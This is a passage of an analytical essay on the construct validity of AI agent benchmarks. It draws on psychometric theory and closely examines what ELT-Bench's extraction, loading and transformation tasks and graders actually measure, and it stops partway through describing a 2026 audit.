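# Construct validity of agent benchmarks: when a suite named for one capability mostly exercises another

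## What it means for a benchmark to measure the ability in its name

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a database. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, or suites, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an environment to work in and a rule for scoring the result. Most suites have broad names. The SWE in SWE-bench stands for software engineering, and the ELT in ELT-Bench stands for extracting, loading and transforming data. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how far evidence and reasoning support reading a suite's score as a measure of the ability in its name.

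*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) breaks an agent's test into parts. The agent receives a task, for instance to find out why a sales report shows the wrong totals and fix it. It works in an environment, often an isolated computer with files in a known starting state, and acts through tools that the benchmark provides. When it stops, it leaves an outcome, such as a written answer, an edited file or a new table in a database. A grader then decides whether that outcome counts as success. Some graders are scripts that compare the outcome with a reference answer, called the ground truth. Others run software tests or have a second language model judge the outcome. The score is normally the share of tasks that pass.

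Agents vary from run to run, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs several trials of each task in its own evaluations. Its engineers call the complete record of a trial, including every tool call and intermediate result, a transcript. A pass rate includes none of this detail, so two agents can reach the same score by quite different means.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a research community takes to represent some task or set of abilities. The data and metric don't by themselves show that a benchmark represents the ability in its name, so somebody has to argue that it does. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues) gives the everyday example of LinkedIn, which times people at puzzle games and then tells them that they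 are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". AI developers make the same kind of claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an announcement in which a developer presented SWE-bench results as "agentic coding" and results on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, as "agentic tool use".

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot be observed directly. Accuracy on a given set of questions is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score may support the modest conclusion that it will also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, without supporting the much stronger conclusion that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

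### Construct validity and the evidence for it

Psychologists faced this problem first, when testing people. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity", and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then gave the subject its classic treatment in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They describe a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Hunger is one of their examples. If an experimenter defines hunger as the time since an animal last ate, the definition settles how to measure it. But a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept that measure, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. Construct validation is meant for cases like this, where no single measure is good enough and researchers have to gather several kinds of indirect evidence.

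Content evidence concerns the choice of test items. The tester defines the full range of what the test is about and samples from it systematically. A driving test in an empty car park may test parking very well but leaves out driving in traffic. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the same worry that a benchmark of "agentic tool use" may cover only the behaviour that is easiest to score automatically, for example by measuring the share of calls to a software interface that succeed.

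Criterion evidence is agreement between a test and an outside measure that people already care about. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but a block test may still predict something that matters on the job. The outside measure can also be available at the time of the test, as when a school wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test and checks that both identify the same good spellers.

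The remaining two kinds of evidence come from correlations with other measures. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske treated them together in 1959 as convergent and discriminant validation. An invented example from Cronbach and Meehl shows both. A psychologist believes that a test measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at .68 with an established anxiety scale and at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are. This is convergent evidence, since measures of the same thing should agree. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims. This is discriminant evidence, which makes it hard to argue that the test measures academic ambition instead.

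Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a single concept that applies to the meaning people give a score, with content and criterion evidence both used to support that meaning. The interpretation can fail in two ways. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct, as a driving test held only in a car park does. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when poor readers get low marks in history because the exam is written in dense prose, or too easy, as when a sight-reading exam uses a piece that some candidates have already practised.

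Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment, and he warned that what counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably noise in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power", which is a broader construct. Similarly, command-line fluency is noise in a suite named "data analysis" but part of the ability in one named "system administration".

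*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects the idea that validity is a matter of interpretation. It holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. On that view, if "agentic tool use" is not a single attribute, a suite cannot be a valid test of it, however well someone argues for interpreting the scores that way. A reader who sides with Messick can still use the causal condition as a check, by asking whether an agent's score would rise if it improved at the named ability and nothing else.

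### Broad names in AI research

In 2021, Raji and colleagues illustrated the problem for AI researchers with a Sesame Street picture book. Grover visits a museum that claims to hold "everything in the whole wide world", walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues saw the same logic in two benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers treated as a measure of visual recognition in general. GLUE's makers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. The eight or nine remaining tasks all involve classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences, and none tests pragmatics,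 the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

Raji and colleagues concluded that no dataset can measure a general ability, however many tasks it includes. They argued that benchmarks should test concrete, well-scoped tasks, and that researchers should study broader abilities with other methods, such as error analysis or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. The history of GLUE shows only that its tasks were a poor sample of language understanding, and samples can be improved. The argument in principle is that "language understanding" has no defined set of tasks to sample from. That seems right, but Cronbach and Meehl devised construct validation for exactly this situation. The criticism still implies that anyone who gives a finite set of tasks a broad name should provide some evidence, beyond the tasks themselves, that they measure the ability named.

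A large body of such evidence now exists for single-turn tests, in which a model answers a prompt without a long series of actions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and tested whether model rankings agree better within a group than between groups. For capabilities, they often do not. For example, tests of reasoning agree with tests of knowledge about as well as with other tests of reasoning.

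BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, also appears to be mislabeled. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score tracks reasoning tests more closely than it tracks other bias tests. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, and a model can miss that through either prejudice or bad reasoning. Scoring also introduced irrelevant variance. In a regression on both factors, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A large gap in the analysis is that Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor that tends to make strong models better at everything, which could by itself make reasoning and knowledge tests agree. Current scores therefore fail to tell the two abilities apart, but this does not show that they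 are one ability.

Benchmark makers seldom check their own work this thoroughly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut them to 522. Then 29 experts read the 522 and kept 445. One expert coded each paper using a long questionnaire on the phenomenon, task, metric and claims. The team repeated the review for 46 random papers, and agreement corrected for chance averaged .524, where 1 would be perfect. This is moderate agreement, so the percentages are best taken as rough.

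Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions covered contested phenomena, such as "harmlessness". In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon combined several abilities. To select items, 55.2% mapped out a space of tasks and chose at least some items deliberately from it, while 17.1% drew items at random. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which uses data that is already available. (The article gives 27.0% both as the share that mixed convenience sampling with other methods and as the share that used it at all, so the total is either 27% or about 39%.) Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenience sampling with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows its questions will not predict how well models handle larger numbers.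 Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

One figure cuts the other way. The reviewers judged the claims in the results consistent with the paper's own definition in all but 18 cases. Blatant overstatement inside the papers is rare, then, and the trouble presumably lies between the definition and the tasks, or arises later, when other people quote the score under the benchmark's name. The review also leaves out suites that companies release without a conference paper. Bean and colleagues ended with eight recommendations:

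1. Define the phenomenon, state which aspects the benchmark excludes, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for instance by testing on its own whether a model can produce the required output format.
3. Build a representative set of items by sampling the space of possible tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any reused dataset.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data.
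6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, and check whether they stem from the named ability or from something else.
8. Justify construct validity, with reasons for each choice from the definition to the score.

### Task validity, outcome validity and the gap between name and content

An agent benchmark can go wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice test because it involves environments, tools and open-ended outcomes. Zhu and colleagues, who wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks, set out two conditions for validity. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task.

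Flaws in a benchmark's tasks or its graders can make agents look more or less capable than they are. KernelBench, a suite for writing programs that run on graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them without computing anything. In WebArena, a suite of tasks on websites, limits on the rate of requests stopped agents that may well have had the ability to complete the tasks. In grading, KernelBench's tests let through enough faulty programs to overstate agents' success by 31 percentage points, according to Zhu and colleagues. Anthropic describes the opposite error, in which an agent "failed" a task as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

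In Messick's terms, these are all cases of construct-irrelevant variance. The leaked answers and lax tests make a suite easier for reasons unrelated to the ability, and the rate limits and rigid grader make it harder. The two conditions don't address construct underrepresentation, because each applies to one task at a time. No single task can be solvable exactly when an agent has an ability as broad as software engineering, so "target ability" has to mean something narrow, such as repairing this fault in this program. A suite could meet both conditions on every task and still sample a tenth of what its name covers, and only content evidence would reveal the gap.

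Put together, the older and newer terms give four ways in which a suite's name and its content can part:

- **The suite does not sample a part of the ability.** GLUE has "language understanding" in its name and no task that explores pragmatics.
- **The suite samples a part but does not score it.** An agent may have to choose a tool, call it and interpret the reply, while the grader counts only whether the call succeeded.
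- **The suite scores a part that no longer separates agents.** Desai and colleagues excluded four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one.
- **Agents can pass by another route.** On KernelBench, an agent could fetch the answer from memory and never write a working program.

Underrepresentation includes both the parts of an ability that a suite doesn't sample and the parts it samples but doesn't score. Readers can find the unsampled parts by checking the list of tasks, but they have to check the grader's code to find the unscored parts, because the tasks still include that work.

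Saturation, the state in which nearly all current systems pass, depends on the agents as much as on the tasks. If a suite has two equal halves and every agent comes to pass the first, all the differences in total score come from the second, whatever the suite is called and even though its tasks haven't changed. Messick's account allows for this because it treats scores as a product of the test, the test-takers and the setting, and validity as something that changes over time.

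An agent can also pass by working around the ability the suite is named for, and this is the hardest of the four routes to judge. Reading leaked answers is plainly cheating, but other workarounds are sensible ways to get the job done. Whether those count against the suite depends on whether its name refers to a result or to a particular way of working.

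## ELT-Bench: what its extraction, loading and transformation tasks require

An extract-load-transform (ELT) pipeline brings data from separate sources together so that analysts can use it. A shop, for example, might keep its orders in a database, its customers' complaints in an online ticketing service and its prices in a supplier's monthly file. An analyst who wants to know which customers complain about which products needs this data in one place. The pipeline reads data from each source (extraction), copies it in raw form into a data warehouse, which is a central database built for analysis (loading), and then runs queries in the warehouse that turn the raw copies into tables analysts can use (transformation). The older approach, ETL, transforms the data before loading it, often on a separate server with programs in a language such as Java or Python. As cloud storage became cheaper, more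 companies could afford to load everything first and decide later what to do with it.

ELT-Bench (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) tests whether AI agents can build pipelines that extract, load and transform data. The paper cites estimates that building these pipelines takes over 60% of data engineers' time on warehousing projects, so an agent that could do it would save a lot of work. The suite is a convenient first case because its name lists three kinds of work, and a reader can look for each in the tasks and in the grader.

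### One task, from connection details to finished tables

One task uses a database called "retails", and the agent starts with a folder of files. A configuration file lists the connection details, such as the web address of a data file, the name of the table it holds, and the account, username and password for the warehouse. Another file describes the tables that the finished pipeline should produce, which the benchmark calls data models. One of these has a row for each customer. Its columns include the date of the customer's most expensive order, and the description includes a rule for breaking ties. The folder also holds the names and descriptions of the columns in the source tables, a Terraform file with some starting code, and documentation for the loading tool.

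Each task spreads its source tables across two to five kinds of storage. The five kinds are PostgreSQL (a relational database), MongoDB (which stores documents instead of rows), a web API, a local simulation of Amazon's S3 storage service, and flat files that the agent reaches through links. Sixty of the 100 tasks use all five.

The agent reads from these sources through Airbyte, an open-source tool with ready-made connectors for common sources and destinations, so it doesn't need to write that code itself. It configures Airbyte in Terraform, a language for setting up software through text files. The file needs blocks for the sources, the destination, and the connections between them. The destination is always the cloud warehouse Snowflake. A Terraform command then creates all of this in Airbyte. Next, the agent starts the synchronisation jobs, which read the sources and write their tables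 into Snowflake. The jobs usually take several minutes, so Jin and colleagues supply a script that checks on them until they finish.

The agent transforms the data with dbt, a tool that runs SQL queries in a warehouse and stores each result as a table. The agent writes a profile with the settings dbt needs to connect to Snowflake, writes the queries for the target tables, and runs dbt to build them.

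People do an important part of the extraction work in advance. According to the set-up instructions in uiuc-kang-lab's *ELT-Bench* code repository, whoever runs the benchmark opens Airbyte, imports a file that defines a custom connector for the web API, and publishes it. The agent only has to refer to that connector by its identifier and fill in the settings.

### How text-to-SQL questions became pipelines

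The 100 pipelines contain 835 source tables and 203 data models. Jin and colleagues took 78 of the databases from BIRD, a benchmark for text-to-SQL (writing a database query from a request in ordinary language). The other 22 come from software packages by Fivetran, a company that makes data-movement tools. These packages already define data models, and the suite uses 80 of those models.

BIRD has databases, questions and the SQL queries that answer them, but no data models, so Jin and colleagues had to make the remaining 123. They grouped each database's questions by the table they were about, such as directors or customers. When a group yielded at least five distinct features, they randomly picked five questions with complex SQL and turned each into a column.

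One of the questions was "Which film directed by Abbas Kiarostami has the highest average score?" Without Kiarostami's name, the same question applies to every director, and it becomes a column called highest_average_score_film in a table of directors. This makes the query harder. For Kiarostami alone, it can filter for his films, average each film's scores and take the top one. For the column, it has to rank the films separately for each director, put the top film in that director's row, and handle directors whose films have no scores.

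About 61% of the data models therefore derive from text-to-SQL questions. This is what psychologists call content evidence that the transformation tasks are largely an extension of text-to-SQL.

The sources are also less varied than they look. BIRD stores each of its databases in SQLite, a format that keeps a whole database in one file. Jin and colleagues converted the tables and distributed them over different kinds of storage. The agent has to configure several kinds of connection, but the BIRD tables it collects were already part of the same database. In a real company, the ticketing service and the order database may identify the same customer in different ways, and a data engineer has to reconcile them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that the suite assumes clean input data, whereas real data often has errors and missing values.

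ELT-Bench's developers spent roughly three to five hours of manual work on each pipeline. They checked BIRD's queries and corrected mistakes, because an earlier study had found noise levels of up to 49% in its databases. They also ran about ten test queries on each data model. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) later found that errors remained in the reference answers and the grader.

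Jin and colleagues call ELT-Bench the first end-to-end benchmark for this work and compare it with three earlier suites:

- **Spider2-V** has 494 tasks and tests data tools one at a time. An agent might load data with Airbyte, or run dbt with a query that the task supplies, but it doesn't write the transformation queries or build a complete pipeline.
- **Spider 2.0** has 632 text-to-SQL tasks modelled on company databases. Only 10.8% of them include transformation, and none include extraction or loading.
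- **TPC-DI** is an industry benchmark with a single scenario, in which a retail brokerage combines data from its trading, personnel and customer systems into 18 data models.

ELT-Bench seems to be the first suite to make AI agents complete all the pipeline stages in one task, although its paper's comparison table also marks TPC-DI as end-to-end. TPC-DI measures how quickly a data integration system processes its workload, whereas ELT-Bench measures whether an agent can build the pipeline. Zanoli and colleagues, whose team includes Jin, who also worked on ELT-Bench, draw the same distinction.

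### What the two success rates count

ELT-Bench reports one success rate for extraction and loading together (SRDEL) and another for transformation (SRDT):

SRDEL = pipelines that pass extraction and loading ÷ all pipelines

SRDT = correctly built data models ÷ all data models

To pass extraction and loading, a pipeline must load every source table into Snowflake with the same number of rows as the original. The test for data models is much stricter. Each model must have the same number of rows as the ground truth and contain all the required columns with the right values, though extra columns are allowed.

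SRDEL scores extraction and loading together as a single pass or fail, although the name "ELT" lists them separately. Airbyte does both in the same job, and the grader checks only what has arrived in Snowflake. When a table is missing, the score can't show whether the agent misconfigured the source or the destination. Partial success also gets no credit. Spider-Agent, an agent framework for database work, passed this stage on 57% of pipelines when it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. On another 34%, it loaded some but not all of the sources, and those pipelines scored the same zero as ones in which no data moved.

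A table could arrive with its dates mangled or two of its columns swapped and still pass a row-count check. The transformation grader will catch such damage if a data model depends on the affected column. But half of the pipelines have only one data model, and 24 have more than ten source tables, so some of the loaded data probably gets no check beyond the row count.

SRDT also depends on extraction and loading, because it counts all 203 data models, including those in pipelines that never loaded their data. A mistake in an Airbyte file can therefore lower the transformation score before the agent has written any SQL. Jin and colleagues measured this effect by loading the source tables for the agents and testing transformation alone. The score of the best agent, OpenHands CodeActAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose from 11.3% to 15.8%. Spider-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 3.9%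 to 11.8%, perhaps partly because it no longer used much of its 100-step limit on configuration.

*DAComp* (2025), which presents a later suite of data tasks, reports separate scores to account for this dependence. GPT-5 scores 61.85 on the pipeline-building tasks when each component counts on its own, and 30.49 when failures carry forward to the components that depend on them. ELT-Bench's standard scores don't include a similar comparison, so a reader who sees only SRDT can't tell how much of a low result comes from bad SQL.

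Jin and colleagues also tried MAC-SQL, a text-to-SQL system, on the transformation queries. Given descriptions of the data models and the source tables, it got 15.3% of the data models right, almost as many as the best agent, which could explore the files, run commands and correct itself. MAC-SQL had an easier job because it only had to write queries, not configure dbt. Even so, its score suggests that the SQL was the main obstacle in transformation for the language models of 2025.

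### What went wrong in 2025

The original evaluation combined four agent frameworks with several language models. OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an SRDEL of 73% and an SRDT of 11.3%. The same model reached an SRDEL of only 45% in Augment Agent, 37% in SWE-Agent and 23% in Spider-Agent. With GPT-4o, SRDEL was 15% in Spider-Agent and 1% or less in the other three frameworks. These differences come from the software around the model and the settings of each run, so SRDEL does not measure the model alone.

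Many of the failures came from errors in one field, the Snowflake password in Airbyte's Terraform configuration. The password belongs inside a nested block for login details, but agents often put it elsewhere. They got this field wrong in 8% to 98% of tasks, depending on the framework and model. Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's especially poor record to training data that contained an outdated version of the documentation.

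They also describe a failed run in which the agent wrote its configuration before reading the documentation. It used a resource type that doesn't exist and put the password in the wrong place. Terraform rejected the resource type with an error message, so the agent looked up the right one and corrected it, but left the password where it was. Airbyte's Terraform provider ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so no second error appeared, and the pipeline failed later.

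All 100 pipelines load into Snowflake, so this field comes up in every task. An agent that repeats one mistake in it can fail almost the whole suite, and learning the right syntax can raise its score by almost as much. The 100 tasks are therefore not independent tests of extraction and loading, and a large jump in SRDEL may reflect a small gain in ability.

Spider-Agent with GPT-4o sometimes read the documentation before writing its configuration and sometimes only after an error. Jin and colleagues report success rates of 78.8% when it read first and 9.6% when it wrote first, but their counts, 21 successes in 27 tasks and 6 in 73, give 77.8% and 8.2%. "Success" here means getting the password field right, not passing the whole stage, which only 15 of the 100 pipelines did. The agent chose the order itself, so the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways.

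A second experiment gives firmer evidence because the researchers controlled what the agent could read. When they removed the documentation, SRDEL fell from 21% to 1% for Spider-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 15% to 0% with GPT-4o.

It's not obvious what ability these failures reveal. The agents mostly lacked current knowledge of a particular configuration language and the habit of looking things up before acting. Data engineers need that habit because their tools keep changing, but so does anyone who sets up a web server. Under the causal test of Borsboom and colleagues, I would count the password failures as largely construct-irrelevant for "extraction", because an agent that improved only at extracting data would still put the password in the wrong place. The failures would be relevant to a suite named for configuring data tools.

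Other failures had even less to do with data. Spider-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended 47% of its tasks early because the framework couldn't parse the model's actions. In one example, the model put a closing parenthesis in the wrong place. Results also varied between attempts. Given five attempts at each pipeline, Spider-Agent with GPT-4o passed the extraction and loading stage at least once on 57% of them, but it didn't pass all five times on any pipeline.

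Some mistakes were data engineering errors. In up to 12 tasks, depending on the framework, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet started the same synchronisation job several times, so a table of 100 rows could end up with 300. Others concerned the sources. Airbyte's Terraform setup needs a separate source and connection for each flat file, and 24 tasks have more than one such file. The best agents left some files out in 5 of these tasks, and the worst failed in all 24. Spider-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had particular trouble with MongoDB. The 34% of pipelines that it loaded only partially also suggest problems with the sources. Some tables had reached Snowflake, so the destination was working, and the fault was probably in how the agent had set up or run the remaining connections.

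In the transformation stage, SQL errors made up a larger share of failures for stronger agents. OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet loaded the data for 151 data models and then built 66.2% of them incorrectly. Of those errors, 58% were flawed logic, 32% were tables of the wrong size and 10% were missing columns. Augment Agent, also using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost 71.1% of its data models to invalid actions that stopped the run, so its low SRDT is weak evidence of how well it writes SQL.

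### The kRAIG remark

In March 2026, Siva, Cheung and colleagues at Cisco criticized what the suite covers. Their paper, *kRAIG*, presents an agent that turns requests in ordinary language into data pipelines for Kubeflow, a platform for machine-learning workflows. They tested it on eight ELT-Bench tasks and remarked that in practice the suite "primarily exercises loading and transformation logic". They wrote that kRAIG can extract data in ways the benchmark does not capture, using web scrapers, crawlers, loaders for Hugging Face datasets and custom tools for bringing in data. They concluded that readers should interpret the results mainly as a measure of loading and transformation.

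Siva and colleagues have a stake in this conclusion, because they built a rival to the agents that ELT-Bench evaluates, and their system offers the missing abilities. They also make the remark in passing, without going through the tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit kRAIG with better extraction on this benchmark and attribute much of its advantage to its questions about missing connection details for MongoDB, a data source. The remark may still be right, and anyone can check it against the public tasks.

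### A coverage map of ELT-Bench

A coverage map compares the parts of a job with a benchmark's tasks and grader. The list of parts should come from someone other than the benchmark's makers or critics. Huang, Fossati and colleagues (2026) offer such a list for the early part of the pipeline in *Architectural Design Decisions for Data Ingestion in Big Data Architectures*. They analysed 42 blog posts, product guides and other practitioner sources, identified eight decisions that engineers face, and interviewed five experts to assess the result. The decisions include how to access the data sources, whether data should arrive in batches or as a continuous stream, what triggers a run, and how to monitor it.

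Databricks' *custom connectors* documentation gives more detail on building a connector. Its tests cover authentication, finding the source's schema, reading only what is new, and handling deleted records. It also recommends extra tests for complex logic such as pagination, where an API returns results a page at a time. The map below combines these lists and adds data cleaning, transformation and repair.

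| Part of the work | What the tasks contain | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping or crawling websites | Nothing | Nothing |
| Writing a connector for a paginated API | An API source with a ready-made connector | Only whether the rows arrived |
| Configuring ready-made connectors | Every task, with two to five kinds of source | Row counts, with no partial credit |
| Incremental loads | A one-off load of data that stays the same | Nothing |
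| Continuous streams | Nothing | Nothing |
| Changing source schemas | Fixed schemas with descriptions | Nothing |
| Scheduling | The agent starts the jobs itself | Nothing, though extra runs can add rows |
| Monitoring and alerts | A supplied script that waits for jobs | Nothing |
| Preventing lost or duplicated rows | Part of every load | Row counts |
| Cleaning faulty data | Input that the makers assume is clean | Nothing |
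| Writing SQL transformations | 203 data models | Row counts and all required values |
| Repairing an existing pipeline | Only the agent's own mistakes | Only the final tables |

The map shows which parts are present but not how much each one matters in the job. A later section covers weighted maps. The list from Huang and colleagues is also limited, because they searched only for the phrase "data ingestion" and because guides written to promote products may dwell on what those products do well.

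Siva and colleagues are right that the suite has no scraping or crawling and that agents don't build connectors. The hardest part of extracting data from an unfamiliar API is often working out how it authenticates users, divides its results into pages and reports errors. In ELT-Bench, the imported connector handles most of this, so an agent could score 100% on SRDEL without showing that it can read data from a source that has no existing connector.

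But the remark goes too far in treating extraction as nearly absent. Every task requires the agent to configure several sources, and agents failed at this for reasons unrelated to Snowflake. Using ready-made connectors is also a normal way to extract data. Practitioner sources reviewed by Huang and colleagues describe visual tools with predefined components as the most common and easiest way to build an ingestion workflow. An engineer who connects a company's PostgreSQL database through Airbyte has extracted its data, even without writing code to read it.

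Siva and colleagues give ELT-Bench too much credit for testing loading. The agent loads each table once, into one type of warehouse, from a source that doesn't change. It never has to update yesterday's copy with today's changes, remove records that the source has deleted, or handle a renamed column, which are the problems that make loading difficult in a pipeline that runs every day. Their criticism omits these problems, perhaps because they were thinking about what kRAIG could do that the benchmark didn't measure. The evidence supports a different division from theirs, between configuring standard connectors, which includes some extraction and some loading, and writing SQL transformations, which ELT-Bench tests far more thoroughly.

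Whether this counts as a mismatch depends on how broadly someone reads the name. If "ELT" means setting up a new pipeline with standard tools, the tasks fit it fairly well. Jin and colleagues' claim that the suite covers the full data engineering workflow is too broad, because the suite leaves out most of the work that begins once a pipeline is running. Zanoli and colleagues are more careful. They report that newer models have "largely solved" extraction and loading, but only for the source types and tool configurations that ELT-Bench covers.

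*DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticises ELT-Bench for being confined to a single combination of Airbyte, dbt and a warehouse. Its own 100 tasks, derived from production code at Tencent, use five data-processing engines and include continuous streams. However, an agent in DataClawEval typically begins by connecting to an engine that already has the input tables, so the suite tests the collection of data from separate systems less than ELT-Bench does.

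Other suites have begun to include maintenance. *DAComp* has "Evolution" tasks as well as tasks that require a new implementation, and GPT-5 fully succeeded on at most about 20% of the Evolution tasks in the reported results. *data eng bench*, a set of dbt tasks that run on either Snowflake or a local DuckDB database, has a task named for fixing a division by zero. An agent that repairs someone else's query has to work out what the query was for, which it doesn't need to do when it writes every query itself.

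The *ELT-Bench Inputs* dataset now provides ELT-Bench's 100 tasks for two more warehouses, Databricks and Redshift, with 202 reference tables for each. Running an agent on all three versions could show whether it has learned to load data in general or only how to configure a Snowflake connection. This would not test any new kinds of extraction, because the source tables are the same in every version.

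## ELT-Bench rescored: how better models changed what the suite measures

In 2025, agents often failed ELT-Bench before they had any data to transform. Zanoli and colleagues reran the suite in 2026 with the same SWE-Agent framework, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the newer model rarely had this problem. SRDEL, the share of pipelines that loaded all their source data, rose from 37% to 96%. SRDT, the share of correct data models, rose from 1% (2 of 203) to 22.66% (46 of 203).

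This comparison makes progress look faster than it was, because SWE-Agent was not the best agent of 2025. OpenHands had already reached 73% on SRDEL and 11.3% on SRDT with the older model. From that starting point, SRDEL rose by 23 percentage points instead of 59, and SRDT doubled instead of growing more than twentyfold. Each 2026 figure comes from a single run, because running SWE-Agent on all 100 tasks took over two days and cost $343.

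Zanoli and colleagues also tried Sonnet 4.5 in a simpler agent that uses ReAct, a pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. That agent scored 98% and 20.20%. Published results with other recent models are scarce. Siva and colleagues report 75% and 25% for kRAIG, but on only eight tasks. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so current models may well do better.

### Where the failures arise

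SRDT alone doesn't show whether a data model failed because its source data never loaded or because the agent built the table incorrectly, but other counts in the papers do. Jin and colleagues report that SWE-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the loading stage for databases containing 63 of the 203 data models. The other 140 failed at that stage, and they make up about 70% of the 201 total failures.

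For Sonnet 4.5, Zanoli and colleagues list 194 of the 203 data models as "eligible", which leaves 9 that never loaded. In total 157 data models failed, so the first stage accounts for about 6% of the failures (9 ÷ 157). Parts of their analysis exclude both the four tasks that failed to load and six others in which the agent stopped before creating the tables, but the figure of 194 seems to exclude only the first four. Every task has at least one data model, so excluding all ten tasks would leave at most 193.

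The same calculation works for OpenHands, which loaded the data for 151 data models in 2025, and for the ReAct agent, which loaded it for 199.

| Agent and model | Not loaded | Loaded, but not built correctly | Correct | Share of failures from the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 140 | 61 | 2 | 70% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 128 | 23 | 29% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 148 | 46 | 6% |
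| ReAct agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 158 | 41 | 2% |

The OpenHands row shows that where agents fail depends on the agent framework as well as the year. In 2025, with the same model, most of SWE-Agent's failures came from setting up the data tools, while most of OpenHands' came at later stages.

A failure in the first stage also hides any failure that would have followed in the second. When Jin and colleagues loaded the data in advance, SWE-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet still built only 4.9% of the data models correctly, or about 10 of them. Most of the 140 would therefore have failed even if configuration had succeeded. Better loading also explains little of the rise in SRDT, because perfect loading would have taken the older model only from 2 correct data models to about 10, and the newer one built 46.

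In 2025, the second stage also tested more than SQL. Of the 63 data models for which SWE-Agent had loaded the data, 17.5% failed because a wrong call to Airbyte, the loading tool, returned more text than the language model could process.

Even so, the suite now measures something narrower than it did, although its tasks haven't changed. The loading part is saturated. SRDEL scores of 96% and 98% differ by two pipelines, which could easily be chance. If SWE-Agent loaded every pipeline perfectly, it would gain at most 9 data models, or 4.4 percentage points of SRDT. For agents using Sonnet 4.5, almost all the remaining failures come from transformation, so Siva and colleagues' description of the suite as mainly exercising loading and transformation is too broad.

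Based on the 96%, Zanoli and colleagues advise developers of future benchmarks to concentrate on harder stages of the pipeline, and write that practitioners can "confidently deploy" agents for extraction and loading. The advice to practitioners goes well beyond the evidence, which covers only one-off loads through ready-made connectors. Benchmark developers could also make extraction harder, for example by including an API that has no connector or a source whose columns change between runs.

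### How the audit worked

Zanoli and colleagues were surprised that the newer model's SRDT was still only 22.66%, given that text-to-SQL systems now exceed 81% accuracy. Part of the gap arises because a text-to-SQL question has one answer, while a data model passes only if all its required columns are right. If an agent had an independent 81% chance of getting each column right, it would complete a five-column table only 35% of the time. ELT-Bench's data models have about 12 columns on average, though some are simple identifiers.

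They also suspected the benchmark itself, and audited it in five steps:

1. They selected the failures to examine. Of the 96 pipelines that loaded, 9 passed completely and 6 had missing tables because the agent stopped early. The other 81 produced tables that failed the comparison with the ground truth, with 660 mismatched columns across 136 data models.
2. For each of the 81 tasks, they put the task description, the source data, the reference tables and the agent's queries and output in one folder.
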